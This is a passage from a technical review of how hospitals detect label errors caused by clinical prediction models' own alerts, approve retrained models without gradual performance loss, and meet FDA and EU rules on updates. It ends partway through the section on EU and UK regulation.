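Confident learning can flag correct labels as errors when the label records an uncertain outcome. Of two patients with the same features and a 22% risk of deterioration, one may deteriorate while the other stays well, and the method treats the deterioration as a likely error because it is the less expected result. Confident learning is better suited to conditions already visible in the data, such as a disease on an image, than to predictions of what will happen to a patient.

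*Quantifying deep neural network uncertainty for atrial fibrillation detection with limited labels*, for instance, used confident learning to remove suspect labels from a clinical training set. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) tested more directly how many errors the method finds, though outside medicine, by comparing it with a review of 40,000 document pages. The review found that 11.8% of labels were wrong or doubtful, while confident learning estimated an error rate of 2.0% to 6.0%, depending on the model. With default settings, it found less than a quarter of the wrong labels. Flagging every page on which the model disagreed with the label found 23.5% to 38.4% of them. *Adaptive Label Error Detection* (2026) also reports that confident learning misses many wrong labels, especially when label errors have already degraded the model.

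The method can thus flag far too many records or far too few, so a hospital should not use its estimate in place of a chart review. The hospital also should not use the method to correct test labels. *Optimizing CNN-Based Diagnosis of Knee Osteoarthritis* applied cleanlab to the validation and test images as well as the training images, to assess performance on better labels. But those corrections came from a model, so a similar model could score higher afterwards because it makes the same mistakes.

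#### Errors that the model caused

Wrong labels are even harder to find when they come from the model's own false alarms. Adam and colleagues (2022) tested three ways of finding them. Leave-one-out retrains the model with and without a record, and flags the record if the model does better on validation data without it. Data Shapley extends this by averaging the effect of adding a record to many subsets of the data. The simplest method flags records for which the model's prediction was uncertain.

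The first two methods took too much computing to run on the intensive care records, so the researchers used two non-medical datasets. On income data, all three methods found random errors better than chance but did poorly on errors caused by the model. On data about credit risk, which is harder to predict, none beat chance at finding them. A false alarm usually involves a patient who resembles a true case, so the record doesn't look unusual once its label turns positive.

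### Dropping, reweighting or correcting records

A team that cannot identify the wrong labels can drop every record that might be affected. In Adam and colleagues' worst-case simulation on intensive care records, dropping all new patients whom the model had flagged worked better than any other method they compared.

Leaving out flagged patients discards a lot of information. In the batch of 2,000, the current model flags 400 patients, including 120 of the 200 true cases. Without these 400, the new records contain nobody with a risk above the alert threshold. If a new treatment halves the risk for such patients, or a new infection doubles it, the retrained model cannot learn this and has to rely on old records. The remaining records still allow unbiased estimates of risk for the patients in them, because the model flags patients by their features, not by what later happens to them.

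Colacci and colleagues tested a narrower rule in their simulated retraining of CHARTwatch. They removed patients who had triggered an alert but had not deteriorated, since the alert might have prevented the deterioration. They concluded that removing these patients may help reduce contamination bias.

The rule's drawback is that it selects patients by their outcome. Suppose the model flags 150 patients, of whom 60 would deteriorate without an alert, and alerts prevent six of those cases. The records then show 54 patients who deteriorated and 96 who did not. Removing the 96 eliminates six misleading labels but also 90 correct ones, and every flagged patient who remains is a case. In the new records alone, such patients would appear to have a 100% risk instead of 40%. Older records would dilute the effect, and the AUC might not reveal it, so a team that uses this rule should check calibration.

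#### Giving suspect records less weight

Reweighting keeps all the records but reduces the influence of those that seem unreliable. The second-best method in the 2022 comparison, LRE, needs a small set of records with correct labels. At each training step, it gives no weight to a record if learning from it would not improve predictions on that set. When there was no feedback loop, LRE did worse than ordinary retraining because it slowed learning from new data.

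Tjandra and Wiens (2023), in *Leveraging an Alignment Set in Tackling Instance-Dependent Label Noise*, use chart-reviewed cases to learn which labels to trust. They train one network to predict the outcome and another to estimate the probability that a recorded label is correct, given the label and the patient's features. That probability becomes the record's weight in training. Used alone, these weights would make the model neglect groups with many labelling errors, such as women if doctors often miss their heart disease. The method therefore divides each group's weights by the estimated share of its labels that are correct.

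The method was tested on intensive care records from the MIMIC-III database, with some labels deliberately changed. The reviewed cases made up 2% of the training data, or about 250 patients for predicting respiratory failure. On a combined measure of AUC and equal performance across racial groups, the method scored 0.84 for this task, compared with 0.81 for the next best method.

In further tests, 20% of the majority group and 40% of the minority group had wrong labels. Performance declined noticeably when reviewed cases made up 3% or less of the training data. It also declined when one group dominated the reviewed cases. These error patterns differ from those in most hospitals. The researchers changed labels in both directions, and only about 4% of patients had the outcome, so false positives would far outnumber true cases.

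Other techniques need no reviewed cases. Yang and colleagues tested three of them on NHS emergency department records, using models that predict COVID-19 infection. Label smoothing replaces a label of 1 with a slightly lower number and a label of 0 with a slightly higher one, to discourage overconfident predictions. Mix-up trains the model on weighted averages of two patients and their labels. Neighbour consistency penalises the model for giving similar patients different predictions. The researchers relabelled 10% to 40% of the positive cases as negative and found that some of these techniques substantially reduced the models' tendency to fit wrong labels. But if staff miss 30% of cases among all similar patients, the labels of a patient's neighbours miss cases at the same rate, so none of these techniques can reveal that the model's predicted risks are too low.

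#### Correcting for a known error rate

If the team knows the error rates, it can train the model by applying the learned-risk formula to the model's output and comparing the result with the recorded labels. The output itself then estimates the true risk. Adam and colleagues found that a version of this method, called Hausman rescaling, came third on the intensive care data. They recommend it because it is easy to add and uses few resources. However, it uses a single rate of false positive labels for all patients, although error amplification creates these labels only among flagged patients.

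The correction is only as accurate as the estimate of the error rate. In the worked example, if the team knows that ρ1 is 0.30, dividing the patient's score of 0.154 by 1 − ρ1 restores the true risk of 0.22. But the review of 300 charts narrowed ρ1 only to between 20% and 44%, which puts the corrected risk between 0.19 and 0.28. The alert threshold is 0.20, so the team cannot be sure whether this patient should trigger an alert.

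### Recording who saw which prediction

Methods that drop or adjust flagged patients' records require the hospital to know whom the model flagged. An exposure log could store each prediction with its time, the model version and the alert threshold, along with who received the alert, when they opened it and what they did next. The recipient's response is the hardest of these to interpret. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022) point out in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* that even when a hospital records every decision, it is hard to know how far the model influenced each one.

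Asking clinicians can help, but a doctor who has already seen the prediction may be unable to say what they would otherwise have thought. Adam and colleagues therefore suggest recording the clinician's opinion just before the prediction appears and again just after. The hospital would do this for only a small random sample of patients, to avoid disrupting work. If a doctor planned to move a patient to intensive care before seeing the alert, the alert probably did not cause the transfer. A change of plan after the alert is a reason to treat the outcome with caution.

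The CHARTwatch survey asked clinicians about alerts they had already received, so some of the 36 predictions they described as expected may have seemed obvious only in hindsight.

### Withholding the model from some patients

The most direct way to get labels that the model has not influenced is to withhold its predictions from doctors for some patients. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues propose choosing these patients at random and retraining only on their records. Doctors can still give these patients any treatment.

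Patients who received a score but no treatment are a poor substitute, because doctors often choose not to treat patients who seem to be in less danger.

The held-out group has to be large enough to train a good model, but everyone in it goes without the benefit of the current one. If N is the total number of patients and n the number held out, the cost to minimise is:

total cost = n × cost per patient without a score + (N − n) × cost per patient with a score learned from n patients

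Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues estimated the best size for the group of women who supply training data to update a model that predicts pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. They assumed 400,000 pregnancies over five years, one update in that period, and aspirin for the 10% of women at highest risk. The best size was about 10,300 women, or 2.6%, with a 90% confidence interval from 8,100 to 12,400. A second method gave 13,300, with almost the same expected number of pre-eclampsia cases (8,164 compared with 8,172). They recommend a group that is slightly too large over one that is too small, because the expected number of cases can rise faster when there is too little training data.

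Small hospitals would have to withhold the model from a larger share of patients. Under one common assumption about how accuracy improves with more data, the best size for this held-out group grows with the square root of the number of patients. If everything else stayed the same, a hospital with 20,000 patients would need to hold out about 2,300 of them, or 11%.

#### Is withholding ethical?

The main objection to withholding scores from a held-out group of patients is that a doctor who could use an accurate score has a duty to do so. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, add that the usual justification for a randomised trial does not apply. A trial is acceptable partly because doctors do not know which treatment is better, whereas a hospital uses a model because it believes the model helps. The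 held-out patients would also not have consented, and might reasonably expect their doctor to use every available tool.

The reply is that the alternatives also harm patients, because the model can become less accurate for everyone if the hospital either never updates it or retrains it on outcomes it has influenced. A held-out group confines the harm to fewer people. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that this approach has the lowest total cost in a large enough population, under certain assumptions, including that the data keep drifting and that the model's benefit depends on its accuracy. The proof adds up costs across all patients, so it doesn't show whether imposing them on a few is fair.

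Chislett and colleagues consider withholding predictions defensible for SPARRA, a Scottish model that estimates a person's risk of an emergency admission over the next year, because the danger is not immediate and family doctors have plenty of other information. They reject it for the Epic Sepsis Model, which updates its predictions for hospital patients every 15 minutes, because a missed warning could be fatal and very ill patients cannot freely consent. CHARTwatch seems closer to the sepsis model, especially since unanticipated deaths fell after the hospital introduced it.

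Asking for volunteers would solve the consent problem, but volunteers tend to differ from other patients, so the retrained model might work less well for everyone else. Another option is to withhold the model from whole hospitals or regions chosen at random. Patients in the same place would then receive the same care, but care would differ between places, and a few hospitals may not represent the rest.

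A gradual launch can provide a held-out group without taking the model away from anyone who already has it. During CHARTwatch's launch, for example, patients of five of the seven physician teams were briefly unaffected by alerts to their own doctors. Such a group is useful only during the launch, and its labels still contain the staff's own recording errors, so the hospital has to review these patients' charts too.

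## Approval gates for retrained models

After checking its labels and retraining the model, a hospital still has to decide whether the candidate should replace the current model. An approval gate is a rule or review that the candidate must pass first. A full gate could run in this order:

1. Freeze the candidate, including its alert threshold, and keep an exact copy of the current model.
2. Compare the two models on the same patients, none of whom supplied training data.
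3. Repeat the comparison for each site and patient group, and count the alerts that patients gain and lose.
4. Ask clinicians to review some of the changed alerts and sign off.
5. Run the candidate silently on live patients.
6. Release it to a few clinical teams, then to the rest of the hospital.
7. Keep the old model ready for a rollback, which means a return to the previous version.

### Comparing the candidate with the current model

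Freezing the candidate stops the team from adjusting it until it passes by luck. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, simulated a team with 100 candidates, all slightly worse than the gate should allow. When the team could release any candidate that passed an ordinary test, it released a harmful one in 97.5% of trials. A test that corrected for the number of candidates cut this to 3.0%. In their procedure, if a candidate fails, the current model stays in use and a repaired candidate needs new test data.

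Testing both models on the same patients makes the comparison much more precise. Suppose the current model flags 600 of 1,000 true cases, and the candidate misses 30 of those but flags 10 of the other 400. Sensitivity falls from 60% to 58%, and the standard error of the difference is 0.6 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If the team had tested each model on a different 1,000 cases, the standard error would be 2.2 points, and the same fall could easily be due to chance.

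The team also has to choose what the test must show. A weak gate blocks a candidate only if the data show significant harm, so a small, noisy test makes approval easier. A non-inferiority test approves a candidate only if the data rule out a loss larger than a set tolerance. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a candidate loses 20 points, the tolerance is 5 points and the standard error is 10. The weak gate approves this candidate 56% of the time, and the non-inferiority test approves it less than 0.1% of the time.

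A gate can require the candidate to pass this test in every patient group. Adding groups does not call for a stricter test in each one, because a single failure is enough to block the candidate. But good candidates also fail more often. For decisions scored as right or wrong, the simplest formula in the paper gives this margin of error for a group of n patients, at a 5% error rate:

margin = √(2 × ln 20 / n)

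With 36 patients, the margin is 41 percentage points, and reducing it to 3 would take about 6,700 patients. When Zhang and colleagues tried the gate on images of handwritten digits, with 35 to 37 test images per digit, it rejected every candidate, including some that raised average accuracy from 94.8% to about 95.5%. Less conservative formulas need fewer patients, but a hospital's smallest groups will often be too small for any of them.

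### Sign-off, silent running and release

Before approving a retrained model, clinicians should see which patients would gain or lose an alert, since average performance can hide such changes. They could review 50 patients from each group without knowing which model made which decision. If they would keep most of the lost alerts, the retrained model should be rejected, even if its AUC is high.

During silent running, the retrained and current models both score every patient's live data, but only the current model's alerts reach staff. The team can count how many alerts differ without waiting for patient outcomes. It can also find faults in the data feeds, as the CHARTwatch team did in its silent trial.

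A staged release then limits any remaining problem to a small number of patients. The two physician teams that first received CHARTwatch alerts would see about 95 patients a month, perhaps ten of whom deteriorate. That is enough patients to notice a large increase in alerts, but too few to detect a modest loss of sensitivity.

A rollback is quick only if the old model still works with the hospital's current data. The safest way to ensure this is to keep that model running in the background. The team should also agree in advance on what triggers a rollback, such as an alert rate outside a set range at any site.

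Rolling back restores the old model but does not repair the training data. If wrong labels caused the problem, the next retrained model will learn from them again unless the team removes or corrects them. The records also still contain any outcomes that the withdrawn version influenced while it was live.

### Bio-creep

Suppose a gate allows each candidate to lose one percentage point of sensitivity compared with the current model. If ten candidates in a row each lose one point, all of them pass, and sensitivity falls from 60% to 50%. A gate that compared every candidate with the launch model, the version the hospital first approved, would block the second update and limit the total loss to one point, however many updates followed.

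This is bio-creep, a name that comes from drug trials, in which each new drug may be slightly worse than the last. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, examined the same risk for software. In their simulations, a candidate is acceptable if neither its sensitivity nor its specificity (the share of patients without the outcome whom it does not flag) is more than 5 points worse than the comparison model's, and at least one is better. They describe two simple policies:

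- Reset compares each candidate with the most recently approved model.
- Baseline compares each candidate with the launch model.

Both policies apply an ordinary test with a 5% error rate each time, and neither limits the errors that build up over a long series of tests. If ten unacceptable candidates each have a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%.

#### Two error rates for a series of updates

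Feng and colleagues therefore define error rates for the whole series and design separate policies to control them. They call an approval bad if the new model is unacceptable compared with any model approved before it. The bad approval count is the expected number of bad approvals in a recent window, such as the last 15 rounds.

The bad approval and benchmark ratios take account of progress as well. A benchmark is an approved model that has also passed a test of being better than the previous benchmark. Leaving aside some statistical detail, the ratios are:

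- bad approval ratio = bad approvals / (1 + new benchmarks)
- bad benchmark ratio = benchmarks that were not really better / (1 + new benchmarks)

The policy that controls the count of bad approvals tests each candidate against every previously approved model, from oldest to newest, and stops at the first failure. Each candidate's test uses part of a fixed allowance (0.2 expected bad approvals in the simulations), and that part becomes available again once the test leaves the window. The policy that controls the ratios works similarly but enlarges the allowance whenever it finds a new benchmark, so a developer whose updates keep improving the model can get later updates approved faster.

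The table gives average sensitivity in three of the simulations. The first two columns show it at the end, and the last shows its average over the whole period.

| Policy | Candidates slowly get worse | Candidates improve and worsen in turn | Retraining on growing data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the launch model | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% |
| Approve everything | No better than chance | 71.1% | 92.2% |
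| Reset | 71.5% | 80.1% | 84.0% |
| Baseline | 77.9% | 74.9% | 84.5% |
| Control the bad approval count | 77.8% | 79.9% | 82.5% |
| Control the two ratios | 77.7% | 79.9% | 82.5% |

In the first simulation, each candidate was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, with the measures alternating. Reset approved about nine updates over 200 rounds, and performance fell by roughly seven points on both measures.

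Baseline did badly in the second simulation because, once the model had improved, it kept approving versions that were worse than the one in use but still acceptable compared with the launch model. Comparing new versions with the launch model therefore limits the total loss but does not protect later gains. The policies with error control avoided both problems, but they approved updates more slowly when retraining was steadily improving the model.

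These policies cannot control errors indefinitely without blocking many good updates. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts could do a full review every couple of years and leave the updates in between to an automatic policy. Their main results assume that the patient population stays constant. In one simulation where the better of two models changed over time, the policy that controls the bad approval count ended with a sensitivity of 63%, compared with 77% for the unchanged launch model.

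### Approving updates when patients change

Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, addresses changing populations with a method that learns which approval policy to trust. It runs several policies side by side, from approving everything to approving nothing, and gives each a weight. After each period, it updates the weights according to how well each policy's chosen models predicted:

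new weight ∝ old weight × e^(−λ × loss)

The loss measures prediction error on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ sets the speed of learning. With λ at 1.6, a policy with a loss of 0.08 gains 21% in weight in one period relative to a policy with a loss of 0.20. After ten such periods, the ratio of their weights has grown by a factor of 6.8.

The system can also abstain, giving no prediction and incurring a fixed penalty. Feng proves that if the population changes by a limited amount between periods, suitable settings keep the expected average loss below the abstention penalty plus a chosen margin. In simulations, the method abstained more when changes in the population kept worsening the performance of new models.

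Feng also tested it on intensive care records from MIMIC-IV, using a model that predicted death in hospital and was refitted every quarter on the previous two years of data. A fixed model's loss rose from 0.08 to 0.10 over ten years. The new method had an average loss of about 0.08, while approving every update did slightly better, at 0.075. The records changed slowly, so this was an easy test for a policy that approves everything.

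Abstaining suits some tools better than others. A doctor can manage without a readmission score, but if a deterioration tool abstains, the lack of an alert may look the same as a reassuring result.

### Updates that only appear to be better

A candidate model can also look good because the team used the same records to select and evaluate it. If a team tries many settings and keeps the best, it will tend to overestimate the gain, since the best score is partly due to chance. Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, calls an update a false improvement if it scores better than the current model in validation but not on separate data. Across five datasets, 38% to 64% of updates with a validation gain of half a point or less were false improvements, compared with at most 4% of those with a gain above two points.

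The BRIDGE gate uses labelled records that the team already has:

1. Fit the models on one part of the records, usually 630, and divide another 1,800 into three equal folds.
2. Choose the best candidate on two folds and compare it with the current model on the third. Repeat until each fold has served once as the judge.
3. Pool the three comparisons and resample them 20,000 times (a bootstrap) to see how much the gain varies by chance.
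4. Accept an update only if the 5th percentile of the resampled gains exceeds a margin of 0.005.
5. After acceptance, choose the final candidate again using all 1,800 records.

The clinical evaluation covered 12 tasks built from existing records, including deaths in intensive care, deaths from COVID-19 and diagnoses that people reported in US health surveys. Sunaryono repeated each task 200 times, which gave 2,400 decisions. The main measure was net benefit at an alert threshold t:

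net benefit = (correct alerts − false alerts × t/(1 − t)) / patients

With a threshold of 0.20, four false alerts cancel out one correct alert.

A rule that accepted every validation gain approved 2,266 updates, of which 453 (20.0%) were false improvements. BRIDGE approved 1,199 updates, none of them false improvements, but it rejected roughly 300 useful updates that the simple rule approved. Per 100 decisions, BRIDGE approved 49.9 updates that gained more than the margin on separate data, about a fifth fewer than the simple rule's 62.4. On 11 other datasets, it rejected more than half of such updates.

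The drop to zero false improvements in the clinical test is less decisive than it looks. All the false improvements came from two surveys, and the difference was not statistically significant when the analysis treated the six data sources as the units. Reserving a third or half of the 1,800 records for a final test also let through no false improvements, though it approved fewer useful updates (41 to 46 per 100 decisions). BRIDGE also let none through without the separate folds, so the lower bound and the margin accounted for most of the reduction in this test.

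The candidates also differed from routine retraining because they used new thresholds and new combinations of models instead of refitting the model on newer records. Part of the gain came from correcting the starting model's threshold of 0.5, which was unsuitable for a measure based on a threshold of 0.20. The approved updates raised the number of patients flagged from 98 to 386 per 1,000.

BRIDGE requires each update to improve the chosen measure rather than allowing a loss, so bio-creep in that measure can come only from updates it approves by mistake. Sunaryono leaves to future work how to limit such mistakes across a series of updates.

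### Certificates that an update does no harm

If two models make the same decision about a patient, that patient's label cannot affect which model has the lower error rate. The difference between their error rates therefore cannot exceed the share of patients on whom they disagree. Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, bases an approval gate on this fact.

The gate first measures how often the current and retrained models disagree on unlabelled patients. If that rate is clearly below the tolerance, the gate certifies the update without labels. Otherwise, it requests labels for a random sample of the disagreements and keeps recalculating a range for the difference in error rate until it can certify that any increase in error is below the tolerance or show that the retrained model is worse. The error guarantee holds however often the team checks the results.

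The number of labels the gate needs grows with ρ²/ε², where ρ is the disagreement rate and ε is the tolerance. For a team that labels patients at random, it grows with ρ/ε². With disagreement on 10% of patients, the gate would need roughly a tenth as many labels as random labelling. In tests on text, document and image data, 56% of the harmless updates needed no labels. Those with more disagreement needed a median of 327 labels instead of 2,906.

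A hospital would need a measure that gives missed cases more weight than the overall error rate does. If 100 of 1,000 patients have the outcome, allowing the overall error rate to rise by one percentage point permits ten extra errors. If all ten are true cases who lose their alerts, sensitivity falls by ten percentage points. The hospital would also have to choose which disagreements to label before looking at the outcomes, because reviewing mainly the patients who deteriorated would bias the result.

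Balachandran also tested models retrained on wrong labels. When 30% of the training labels were corrupted at random, the typical candidate disagreed with the current model in 1.5% of cases and its error rate rose by 0.84 percentage points. When 40% of the labels in a fifth of the classes were corrupted, disagreement was 1.8% and the error rate rose by 0.88 points. Both increases are below a tolerance of one point, so the gate could correctly certify such updates even with perfect test labels. Ten successive updates that each added 0.84 points would raise the error rate by 8.4 points, even if every certificate was correct.

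Balachandran shows how to divide an error allowance over an endless series of updates so that the chance of issuing even one false certificate stays low, and says that this rules out bio-creep in that sense. However, this method does not limit the total loss that the certificates permit. Zhang and colleagues warn that these losses can accumulate, and suggest comparing every release with a fixed reference or setting a budget for the total loss.

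A certificate can also cover where an update changes a model's behaviour. *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) proposes that developers declare, before training, the region of the data in which the model may change. A test that needs no labels then checks whether the model behaves the same elsewhere. A hospital that wanted better predictions for patients recovering from surgery could use such a test to check that alerts for other patients had not changed. The method suits a targeted repair better than a full refit, which can change scores throughout the hospital.

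### Keeping the rankings clinicians rely on

Clinicians learn when to trust a model, and an update that makes new mistakes can upset that judgement even if it makes fewer in total. Ötleş, Denton and Wiens (2023), in *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility*, measure how much of the current model's correct ranking survives. They take every pair of one patient with the outcome and one without:

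compatibility = pairs that both models rank correctly / pairs that the current model ranks correctly

The AUC does not determine compatibility. If both models have an AUC of 0.75, each ranks 75 of 100 pairs correctly, but they might share as few as 50 of those pairs, which would make compatibility 67%. The researchers also penalised lost rankings during training. In a test on mortality prediction with MIMIC data, this produced more compatible models without reducing their ability to rank patients.

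### When the gate uses the same wrong labels

An approval gate can pass a model that has drifted if the gate's test labels contain the same errors as the training labels. In the validation example, the candidate model removes alerts for 100 of 1,000 patients. Each of those 100 has a true risk of 22%, slightly above the alert threshold of 20%, so their alerts are just worth sending. The table shows how removing them appears to change net benefit.

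| Labels that the gate uses | Recorded cases among the 100 patients | Change in net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed by clinicians | 22 | −0.0025 |
| Staff miss a random 30% of all cases | 15.4 | +0.0058 |
| Staff miss 60% of cases outside the highest-risk group | 8.8 | +0.0140 |

The candidate does slight harm, but both sets of faulty labels make it look like an improvement. With 1,800 records, BRIDGE would usually refuse it in the second row, because the lower bound on the gain would be close to zero. In the third row the lower bound would be about 0.009, well above the margin, so BRIDGE would usually accept it. More records would reduce the uncertainty around the false gain without correcting it.

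BRIDGE's clinical results cannot show how often this happens. In eight of the 12 tasks, the label was a survey participant's self-reported diagnosis, and the separate data used to judge each update was labelled the same way. A participant with undiagnosed kidney disease would count as healthy throughout.

The acceptability test of Feng and colleagues is more robust in this example because it checks sensitivity separately. If staff miss a random 30% of cases, measured sensitivity still falls from 60% to 38%, far beyond the 5-point margin, so the candidate fails. But if staff record none of the cases among the 100 patients, measured sensitivity no longer falls, and the candidate passes because it sends fewer false alerts.

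Drift can also pass an approval gate when each update adds only a little. If wrong labels lower the model's sensitivity by two percentage points at each update, a gate that allows a five-point loss relative to the current model may approve every update. With enough cases, a comparison with the launch model would catch the drift at the third update, when the total loss reaches six points. This comparison works even with faulty records, as long as staff miss the same share of cases among patients with and without alerts.

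Other gates give less protection. Balachandran's method would identify the 100 patients on whom the models disagree, but in the second row the recorded labels would agree with the candidate for about 85 of them. Even with confirmed labels, the candidate would have the lower overall error rate, because it would be right for 78 of the 100 and that measure treats a missed case and a false alert as equally bad. Only the certificate that uses no labels is unaffected by wrong ones, and it would not apply to an update that changes a tenth of all decisions.

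The rank-based compatibility score would be perfect here, since both models rank the patients in the same order. Feng's learning method assumes that every patient's label is correct, so faulty labels would shift its weights towards policies that approve whatever fits the records.

### What a chart-reviewed reference set adds

Confirmed labels for all 1,000 patients would show that the candidate misses 22 of the 60 true cases that the current model flags and catches no new ones. Sensitivity falls by 22 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 8, so a gate with a 5-point tolerance would reject the update. Clinicians can count these newly missed cases by reviewing only the 100 charts on which the models disagree, but they need a wider sample to estimate sensitivity, which depends on the total number of true cases.

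Small losses are far harder to rule out. Suppose a candidate model catches 3% of true cases that the earlier model missed, and misses another 3% that the earlier model caught. Even though the two models are equally sensitive, a non-inferiority test needs about 65 true cases to rule out a 5-point loss of sensitivity and about 1,600 to rule out a one-point loss. If a tenth of patients have the outcome, the test requires reviewing roughly 650 or 16,000 charts, respectively. A hospital that reviews 1,000 charts a year could plausibly enforce a 5-point limit against the launch model, but not a one-point limit at every update.

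Even a set that the hospital keeps up to date becomes less reliable with repeated use. Each time the team uses it to choose among candidate models, they tend to pick those that happen to suit its charts. The team could reserve each quarter's 250 new charts for the final decision, but these would contain only about 25 cases.

The current model's alerts also distort the set. If they prevent a tenth of the outcomes among the patients with a 22% risk, reviewers would correctly find about 20 cases per 100 such patients instead of 22. Removing the alerts would then appear to raise net benefit by 0.0003 instead of lowering it by 0.0025. Because the alerts had worked, a model that dropped them would score slightly better at the gate. Labels from patients whose clinicians saw no alerts avoid this problem.

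Data drift can also make the launch model too easy to match. If its sensitivity falls from 60% to 50% as patients change, a candidate with 46% sensitivity is still within five points of it. The hospital can also require every candidate to reach a fixed minimum, such as 55%, on newly reviewed charts. If none does, the hospital has to decide whether any version of the model is still worth using.

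## What regulators require and what hospitals do

Hospitals and vendors can adopt an approval gate voluntarily, but for some models the law also restricts changes after release. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews software that counts as a medical device. If the maker changes the device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness, the maker normally has to submit it for review again. A vendor that retrained its model every year could therefore face a review every year.

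A predetermined change control plan lets the maker avoid these repeated reviews. The maker describes its planned changes and how it will make and test them, and the FDA authorises the plan together with the device. The maker can then release any update that follows the plan without a new submission.

### The US change plan

According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), a plan should have three parts:

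- a description of each change, including how often it will happen, whether software or people will carry it out, and whether every hospital will get the same version
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and release
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination

The FDA reissued this guidance in August 2025 and kept its three parts. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) describes the new edition's recommendations on data and retraining in similar terms. Neither edition is binding, so makers can take another approach if it satisfies the law.

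Retraining on new records can qualify for a plan if the patient population and the type of input stay the same. The table lists what makers should specify under the 2024 text.

| Stage | What the maker should specify |
|---|---|
| Data | How it will collect and exclude records, establish each patient's true condition, and keep test data away from developers |
| Retraining | What triggers it, which parts of the model may change, and how to avoid fitting chance patterns |
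| Testing | The measures, sample size and pass marks, all set in advance |
| Release | How updates reach users, what the maker will tell them, how it will monitor the device, and when it would return to an earlier version |

The maker should compare each update with both the original device and the latest version, which helps to prevent bio-creep. If an update misses a pass mark, the maker should record the failure and not release the update. However, the maker may repeat the test if an investigation finds that the cause of the failure had nothing to do with the plan.

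In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a manufacturer wants to retrain an alarm for unstable intensive-care patients to reduce false alarms. Under the manufacturer's plan, the update must reduce false alarms significantly and keep sensitivity within a fixed margin of the original device's. An update that meets both conditions needs no new submission. In a variation on the example, the retrained model also turns out to predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer has to file a new submission before claiming this ability, because the plan did not cover it.

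Most AI devices reach the US market through the 510(k) route, which requires the maker to show that a device is substantially equivalent to an older one. If the older device has changed under its own predetermined change control plan, the maker must compare the new device with the version from before those changes. The maker can compare against the changed version only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

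### Labels in the change plan

The guidance covers label quality under the name "reference standard", which it defines as the most suitable standard for establishing a patient's true condition. It lists questions for makers to consider about what happens to unclear cases and whether software produces any of the labels. If clinicians decide the labels, the questions also cover how many clinicians there are, what information they see, and how the maker combines their judgements.

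Another question is whether the reference standard for an update differs from the one that supported the original device. Suppose a maker first tested a sepsis model on clinician-reviewed charts but plans to retrain it on billing codes. If the maker answered honestly, the FDA would learn of the change and could ask how many sepsis cases the codes miss.

In the guidance, the FDA also asks whether errors in an imperfect reference standard are independent of the device's errors or positively correlated with them. They are correlated when a maker retrains and tests a model on labels with the same fault, as in the validation example. The FDA does not specify what a maker should do if the errors are correlated.

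Makers can give weak answers to these questions. The guidance sets no maximum error rate and does not call for chart review in every case. None of its example questions covers whether the device's earlier alerts influenced the outcomes in the new records, although a general question about bias in new data could lead a maker to consider this.

FDA reviewers also cannot check the labels that future updates will use, because the maker writes its plan before those records exist. They can assess only how the maker intends to obtain the labels. If staff start recording fewer cases two years later, an update trained on those records may still follow the plan. When the maker next submits the device, the agency will ask how the device currently performs, but it does not intend to re-examine whether updates made under the plan were adequate.

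### Decision support outside device regulation

A change plan applies only to software that the FDA regulates as a device. US law excludes decision-support software that meets four conditions, which the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains in a version dated 29 January:

1. The software does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. It works with medical information, such as a diagnosis or a single laboratory result.
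3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not have to rely mainly on the software.

Under the 2022 guidance, software that gave a single output instead of a list of options usually failed the third condition and was therefore a device, according to FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*. Under the 2026 text, a specific output or directive still fails the condition. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements.

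Urgency often determines which side of the line a tool falls on, as three pairs of examples from the guidance show.

| The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | The FDA regulates the tool as a device |
|---|---|
| Predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, to help with planning | Predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate action |
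| Recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Recommends a care pathway for acute back pain after an injury |

The FDA still treats software as a device if it alerts staff to sepsis or detects deterioration from hourly pulse and oxygen readings, so a US hospital could not consider a system like CHARTwatch exempt. The FDA reasons that clinicians in urgent situations have too little time to check a recommendation and are more likely to over-rely on it.

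Readmission scores are harder to classify. A score that predicts readmission within a month resembles the long-term cardiovascular example, but the guidance treats a tool that predicts heart failure hospitalisation from daily readings as a device.

An exempt model can learn from wrong labels as easily as a regulated one. A tool that suggests blood tests using a model trained on recorded diagnoses, like those in the UK Biobank study, might well be exempt. If so, its maker could retrain it without FDA review.

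A separate federal programme certifies health record software against criteria that include requirements on decision support. *AI Resources*, from the nonprofit patient safety organisation ECRI, describes a proposed rule, HTI-5, that would remove more than half of these criteria, including some on decision support.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

EU device law requires that, before going on sale, most software that informs diagnosis or treatment be assessed by an independent body. The EU's AI Act classifies AI devices as high-risk if they need this assessment, and adds two duties relevant to wrong labels. Article 10 requires training, validation and test data to be as free of errors as possible. If a system continues to learn after release, Article 15 requires its maker to eliminate or reduce the risk that biased outputs influence the system's future inputs.

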